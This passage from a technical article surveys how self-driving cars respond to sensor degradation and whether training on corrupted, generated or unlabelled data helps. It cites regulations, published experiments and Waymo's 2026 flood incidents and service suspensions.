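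Slowing down is often enough when the sensors still work at shorter range. But choosing a safe speed requires an estimate of the current detection range, which a general "unfamiliar input" alarm does not provide.

*Toward the Cognitive-Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (Shan, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually explicit rules for a driverless racing car that reached 256 km/h. The car's response depends on which data it has lost.

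| Lost data | Response |
|---|---|
| Position from satellites or from LiDAR, but not both | Continue normally |
| Speed from an optical sensor | Drive more slowly, with cautious limits |
| Position from both satellites and LiDAR | Emergency stop |
| Wheel speed | Emergency stop |
| Acceleration and rotation | Emergency stop |

The car also compares its sensors with each other. If the speeds measured by the optical sensor and the wheels differ greatly in a large enough share of recent measurements, the car makes an emergency stop, so an isolated spike has no effect. Losing the optical sensor only slows the car. Responding more strongly to seriously inconsistent readings is sensible because wrong data can corrupt the estimate of the car's motion. The detector MoME likewise did much worse with a faulty LiDAR than with none.

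When several checks call for different responses, the car follows the most cautious one. This protects against a fault that only one check detects, but the false alarms of all the checks add up. The rules also cover only the car's own position and motion, so they would not slow the car if the LiDAR still located it correctly but the car's software failed to detect an opponent.

On public roads, a car with a driver can hand over control. UN Regulation No. 157 governs automated lane keeping, in which the driver may look away but must be able to take over on request. The system must keep driving while it waits, and if the driver does not respond, it must begin a manoeuvre to stop the car. The manoeuvre normally starts no sooner than ten seconds after the request, with braking of no more than 4 m/s², but it may start immediately if there is a severe failure. The regulation also requires strategies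 for weather that shortens the sensors' range, such as slowing down or returning control to the driver.

At 110 km/h, a car travels about 306 m in ten seconds and needs another 117 m to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². A system that requests a handover because its cameras are failing may therefore have to drive more than 400 m with those same cameras. The alarm must come while perception is still good enough to drive that distance, or the car needs a second sensor that can guide it that far.

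UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, requires driver assistance systems to monitor whether the driver is paying attention and to escalate their warnings if not. The United States does not apply either regulation, and neither covers driverless robotaxis. UN working groups spent 2025 drafting a broader regulation that would cover them.

A driverless car has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The hard shoulder is usually a safer place to stop than a traffic lane, but getting there may involve changing lanes, which requires a reliable view to the side and rear. A car that has lost only its front camera may still be able to reach the shoulder. If wet snow has covered every sensor, braking in its lane may be the only option.

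## Does training on degraded or unfamiliar data help?

If training can keep perception working in bad conditions, a car can keep driving instead of slowing down or stopping. In FogDrive, training on foggy images recovered about nine tenths of the performance an image detector lost in dense fog. But Panwar and colleagues could simulate as much labelled fog data as they needed, while a developer with a real fleet usually has few labelled recordings of fog, snow or a muddy lens. The available remedies differ in what they use in place of such recordings.

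| Method | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation with corruptions | Labelled clear recordings and a program that damages them | The damage looks unlike real damage |
| Generated scenes | Labelled recordings or road layouts, and a video generator | The images no longer match their labels |
| Self-training | Unlabelled recordings of the new condition | The network learns its own mistakes |
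| Test-time adaptation | Incoming sensor data during the drive | The network learns its own mistakes on the road |
| Large pretrained encoder | A huge collection of general images, plus labelled driving data | The network may be too large for a car |

### Corrupting the training images

Augmentation applies the kind of damage used in benchmarks to the training data. For each image x with label y, a program picks a random corruption T and a severity level, and the network f trains on the damaged image with the original label. Training then minimises the average of

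L(f(T(x)), y)

over images and corruptions, where L is the penalty for a wrong output. The network can no longer depend on a single cue that the corruptions often destroy. If noise keeps wiping out fine texture, for example, the network has to use outlines as well.

Simulating degradation in existing data requires no new recordings or labels, but the original labels must still be correct for the altered data. If simulated fog completely hides a distant pedestrian who is still labeled, the network may learn to guess where pedestrians are from the surroundings.

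### A retrained network in real rain, mud and glare

Lambertenghi and colleagues tried augmentation on the camera network from their street test. They added one randomly corrupted copy of each of the roughly 292,000 training images and retrained the network without changing its design or the training procedure. They drove the full 450 m street with the original and retrained networks, three times each in five conditions, this time using real mud, raindrops and glare.

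| Condition | Runs completed, original | Share of the route driven before failure | Runs completed, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 42% and 62% | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 43–60% | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 13%, 14% and 67% | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 35–61% | 3 of 3 |

In the four adverse conditions, the retrained network completed all 12 runs, while the original completed one. The original's failures were six collisions, four turns that were too sharp and one departure from the road. Retraining did not visibly worsen driving in normal conditions, where the retrained network strayed an average of 1.02 m from the reference path, compared with 1.18 m for the original, and steered more smoothly.

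Three runs are weak evidence about any single condition. A network that completes 37% of its runs in mud has a 5% chance of completing three in a row. The four conditions together are much stronger evidence. If retraining had no effect and all the runs were independent, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 200,000 trials. Runs in the same weather on the same street are not fully independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the split.

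The results are weaker evidence of how reliable the retrained network is. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22%, and the runs total only 5.4 km.

Both networks also drove the street they had trained on. The training data was recorded in autumn and the tests took place in winter, with different cars parked along the road, so neither network could simply repeat a memorised path. But the retrained network may have learned to recognise this street's kerbs and walls despite the damage, which would not help it elsewhere.

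The experiment also lacks a control network trained on the same number of extra clean images. The original network trained until its validation error stopped improving, so more passes over the same images would probably not have closed such a large gap. New clean recordings in different light might have closed part of it.

### Corruptions absent from training

The training corruptions included artificial raindrops, sun glare and splatter, which resembles mud. Success in those three conditions shows that training on even a crude synthetic corruption can help with the real one. In the earlier street test, on a slightly shorter route, the original network drove successfully through the strongest artificial raindrops, but it failed all three runs with real ones. The artificial drops were apparently too easy to test how well the network would handle real drops, though training on them still helped.

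The wet road is the closest thing to an unfamiliar corruption, since none of the camera corruptions seems designed to imitate reflections from the road surface. It also has the weakest evidence. The retrained network succeeded three times and the other network once, and a gap this large in the retrained network's favour would occur by chance one time in five.

In other experiments, however, training on blurred photographs hardly improved the performance of Taori and colleagues' classifiers on new datasets, and training with sensor dropout made two mapping networks worse at handling misaligned sensors. A stricter version of the street experiment would leave glare and raindrops out of the training corruptions and then test the driving system in both.

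### Generated scenes as training data

Image filters can darken a street or add streaks of rain, but they do not add headlight reflections to wet asphalt, as generative video models can. Many of these video models are world models, which learn from recordings to predict or generate how a scene looks and changes.

NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) generates videos from labelled road layouts and 3D bounding boxes around the vehicles. A language model rewrites a clip's description, for example changing a clear evening to a foggy one, while the layout stays fixed. The generator produces seven variants of each real clip, and a vision-language model rejects those with visible errors, about 3% of the total. The remaining clips keep the original labels.

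The table shows how well a lane detector trained on 2,000 real clips performed with and without two kinds of altered clips added to its training data. The score is F1, which weights precision and recall equally. With either kind, each pass through the data used as many altered clips as real ones.

| Test clips | Real clips only | With ordinary image filters | With generated clips |
|---|---|---|---|
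| All | 0.532 | 0.546 | 0.566 |
| Rain | 0.458 | 0.483 | 0.506 |
| Fog | 0.524 | 0.551 | 0.572 |
| Night | 0.547 | 0.558 | 0.581 |

Generated clips helped in every condition, but in rain and fog, filters gave about half of the gain with much less compute. Comparing generated clips with filters is fairer than comparing them with real clips alone, because the network trained only on real clips seems to have had fewer training steps.

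Adding real recordings helped more than adding generated ones. In fog, a camera-based object detector trained on 2,000 real clips had an average precision of 0.167, which rose to 0.195 when generated clips were added. Training on 20,000 real clips instead raised it to 0.272, and adding generated clips to those raised it to 0.289. A developer with the larger archive therefore gains less from generated clips, but still gains something.

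Adding too many generated clips to the training data can make a detector worse overall. On Waymo's public dataset, adding one generated clip per real clip raised the detector's score in extreme weather from 0.468 to 0.478 but lowered its overall score from 0.446 to 0.439. Adding half as many raised both scores. The right mix probably depends on the detector, since a version with six cameras scored slightly worse in fog with one generated clip per real clip than with none.

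These are the developer's own tests, and differences in training time can badly distort such comparisons. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, point out that earlier experiments often trained a detector on generated scenes and then on real ones, and compared it with a detector trained only once, on real scenes. On nuScenes, the detector trained once scored 34.5 mAP, and training for twice as long on the real scenes alone raised this to 38.4. Using scenes from the generators Panacea and SubjectDrive gave 37.1 and 38.1, so the generated scenes had no measurable benefit beyond that of longer training.

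Zeng and colleagues propose inserting 3D models of vehicles and other objects into recorded scenes at chosen positions. A detector trained on 28,130 real samples and 420 edited ones scored 36.1 after the standard training time and 38.7 after twice that time. Its advantage over training on real data alone shrank from 1.6 points to 0.3 with the longer training, and a difference of 0.3 could easily disappear in a repeat run. These tests measured ordinary detection accuracy, so generated scenes may still be more useful for conditions that the real data lack.

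Label errors limit all such methods. If a generator moves a lane marking or removes a cyclist while adding snow, the label no longer matches the image, and the detector learns from the error. *RealWeather* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator to change the weather in recorded videos and rewards it for keeping lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles in place. The reward compares the objects that a segmentation network finds in the input and output videos.

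This comparison is unreliable when the weather changes, because fog can hide a pedestrian who is still in the scene. Ning and colleagues therefore calculate the reward only when the generator leaves the weather unchanged. This avoids penalising the generator for realistic fog, but the reward is never calculated on the foggy videos that a detector would train on.

### Generated scenes as a test

Waymo (2026) announced its own world model in February. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and produces matching camera images and LiDAR data. Engineers can change the weather with a text instruction, rearrange the traffic, or alter the car's driving to see what would have happened. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo's sensors would record in the same place.

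Waymo claims that the model can simulate events its fleet has never encountered, including a tornado and a flooded suburban street. The announcement includes examples but no measurements of how closely the generated sensor data match real data, or of how much the simulations have improved the company's driving. Realism is hardest to judge for events the fleet has rarely or never recorded, which is also where the model is most useful. Genie 3 learned from a wide range of videos, but ordinary videos contain no LiDAR data. If Waymo's vehicles have recorded few floods, the model is largely extrapolating when it generates LiDAR returns from deep water.

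In April, two months after the announcement, a Waymo drove into flood water in San Antonio. The company's ability to simulate flooded streets did not ensure that its car would stop at a real one. The incident does not show that the simulations failed, because the company has not said whether it used them to train or test its cars' response to floods.

In *WorldLens* (2025), outside researchers Liang, Kong and colleagues tested other world models and found that none did well on every measure. Models with realistic textures often broke the laws of physics, while those with stable geometry had less realistic behaviour.

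Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DriveOddsBench*, asked whether generated events happen as often as real ones. They gave eleven world models the start of 200 real driving recordings and had each model generate 16 continuations. They then measured quantities such as the distance to the car ahead in the real continuation and in the generated ones. If a model gets the odds right, the real value is equally likely to take any rank among the 17. The chance that it lies outside the range of all 16 generated values is therefore

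2 / 17 = 11.8%

The measured share ranged from 28% for the best model to 61% for the worst, so all eleven models generated a range of futures that was too narrow or too biased. In one case, chosen to illustrate the problem, the real car ahead braked, but it did not brake in any of the 16 continuations. Liu and colleagues chose their main analyses before they measured any test clip, which makes selective reporting unlikely. The eleven models did not include Waymo's.

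Unrealistic event frequencies matter most when a developer uses simulation to estimate a crash rate. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in 1 of 100 real situations but only 1 of 400 simulated ones, and the planner crashes in a tenth of those cases. The real crash rate is then 1 in 1,000, but the simulated rate is 1 in 4,000. These frequencies matter less in training, where a developer may want far more emergencies than occur in traffic.

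### Self-training on unlabelled recordings

A fleet can record thousands of hours in a new city or climate at little cost, but labelling them is slow and expensive. Unsupervised domain adaptation uses labelled data from the old setting and unlabelled data from the new one. Its self-training form uses two copies of a network, a teacher and a student. The teacher predicts labels for the new images, and the system keeps only the predictions above a confidence threshold. The student trains on these pseudo-labels and the real labels from the old setting. It usually receives a more heavily distorted version of each image than the teacher, so it must learn to make the same prediction from worse input.

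The teacher then moves slightly towards the student:

θ_teacher ← a · θ_teacher + (1 − a) · θ_student

Here θ stands for a network's parameters. With a = 0.999, the teacher's parameters are roughly an average of the student's over the last 1,000 steps, so one bad batch of images cannot abruptly change the pseudo-labels.

Training can help a lot. With labels, it recovered most of the performance HRNet lost on ACDC's bad-weather images. Self-training is meant to recover as much of that performance as possible without labels.

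The threshold removes only low-confidence errors. If the teacher classifies pedestrians in fog as background with 95% confidence, those labels pass a 90% threshold, and the student learns to ignore such pedestrians, as does the next version of the teacher. Common classes such as road and sky also tend to supply most of the confident labels, so rare classes may gain least. Self-training can even lower accuracy, as ST3D did on KITTI, so checking whether adaptation has helped still requires a small labelled test set from the new setting.

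### Updating the network during the drive

Test-time adaptation goes further and updates the network from the data that arrive while it is in use. It needs neither labels nor the original training data. A common objective is to make the network's predictions more certain, measured by their entropy:

H(p) = −Σ p_i · log p_i

Here p_i is the predicted probability of class i. Entropy is zero when one class has a probability of 1, and highest when all classes are equally likely. After each frame or batch, the software changes the parameters θ a little to reduce the average entropy over the N latest predictions:

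minimise (1/N) · Σ H(p(x_n; θ))

Many methods change only the scale and offset that the network applies to its internal features. Fog lowers contrast, which shrinks many of those features, and rescaling can undo part of the effect. When the network's best guesses are mostly right, making it more certain strengthens the right answers.

But the objective doesn't depend on which answer is right. Suppose the network assigns a pedestrian in fog a 40% probability of being a pedestrian and a 60% probability of being background, which gives an entropy of 0.67. Moving the pedestrian probability to either 90% or 10% would reduce the entropy to 0.33. Reaching 90% means passing through 50%, where entropy peaks at 0.69, so small steps that reduce entropy move the probability toward 10% and make the network more certain that nobody is there.

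These errors can build up because every frame changes the network that interprets the next one. In the extreme case, a segmentation network that labels every pixel "road" with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, the best possible score. Driving makes the problem worse because successive frames are so similar. Ten minutes on an empty motorway provide thousands of updates, all from frames without pedestrians. Developers can limit the drift by changing few parameters, skipping unreliable frames, and regularly restoring the original network.

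An uncertainty monitor may not detect the failure, since adaptation lowers the uncertainty that the monitor measures. Test-time adaptation also makes approval harder, because a company tests one set of parameters before release, but each car soon drives with its own.

In *TTA-DAME*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2025) report significant gains in object detection on SHIFT, a simulated dataset in which the weather and time of day change. Their method, entered in a 2023 competition, used training images altered to resemble the new conditions, a network that recognises large changes such as nightfall, a specialised detector for such conditions, and several detectors whose results it merged. Much of this preparation takes place before the drive, so the gains do not show that live updates alone would be enough. *CD-Buffer* (2026) is a more recent test-time method for detection in bad weather. Accuracy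 on recordings does not show how a car would behave when its perception keeps changing.

### Starting from a large pretrained encoder

An encoder is the part of a network that turns an image into features. A developer can use an encoder already trained on a very large and varied collection of images instead of training one on driving images alone. The developer then freezes the encoder and trains only a decoder, which turns the features into boxes or labelled pixels. Because the encoder was trained on many kinds of scene and light, its features may change less between a dry street and a wet one. Freezing it also keeps training on a small driving dataset from overwriting what it learned.

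*DINOv3* (2025) reports 63.0 mIoU on ADE20k, a segmentation dataset of everyday places, using a frozen encoder of 7 billion parameters. This matches the best earlier system and is good evidence that the features are useful without further tuning. However, ADE20k does not measure performance in fog or at night, so the result is only weak evidence of robustness on the road.

Pretrained encoders also combine well with other remedies. *VFM-UDA++* (2025) and *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) use them for domain adaptation, and *Rein++* (2025) adapts them to new segmentation tasks. In self-training, a teacher that starts with better features should make fewer confident mistakes for the student to copy.

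The DINOv3 encoder's size is an obstacle to using it in a car. At two bytes per parameter, its weights alone take up 14 GB, and the decoder has another 927 million parameters. A developer would probably need a smaller version and would have to test whether it is as robust as the larger one. The encoder also learned from photographs, so it doesn't directly help with LiDAR points.

### When training is not enough

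No training method can restore a measurement that the sensor did not make, such as the LiDAR echoes missing in FogDrive's dense fog. In other cases, the sensors work but the developer cannot yet show that the system responds safely. In both cases, the developer can instead restrict the operational design domain so that the car does not drive in those conditions.

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) claims that the company's vehicles handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and says the company was still developing and validating its system for snow.

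A restriction can take effect within hours, as Waymo's did after the San Antonio flood, but it protects only the places and times it covers. A month later, storms flooded streets in Atlanta, and at least one Waymo stalled with water almost up to its headlights. According to NHTSA, the April restriction concerned faster roads, so it may not have covered some of the flooded city streets. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Waymo told AccuWeather that it monitors forecasts and live conditions and may pause service during intense rain or when flash floods are possible. In November the company also suspended service in San Francisco, but only after several robotaxis had become stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell,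 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

Restrictions can also give developers time to improve the software. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped driving on highways in May while it worked on how its cars handle construction zones. It began to return on 25 June with software that recognises these zones better and slows down when the car may be in one, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The return may have been short-lived in California. Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026), from a small local outlet, reports that state regulators barred the fleet from California freeways on 17 November after a series of safety incidents.
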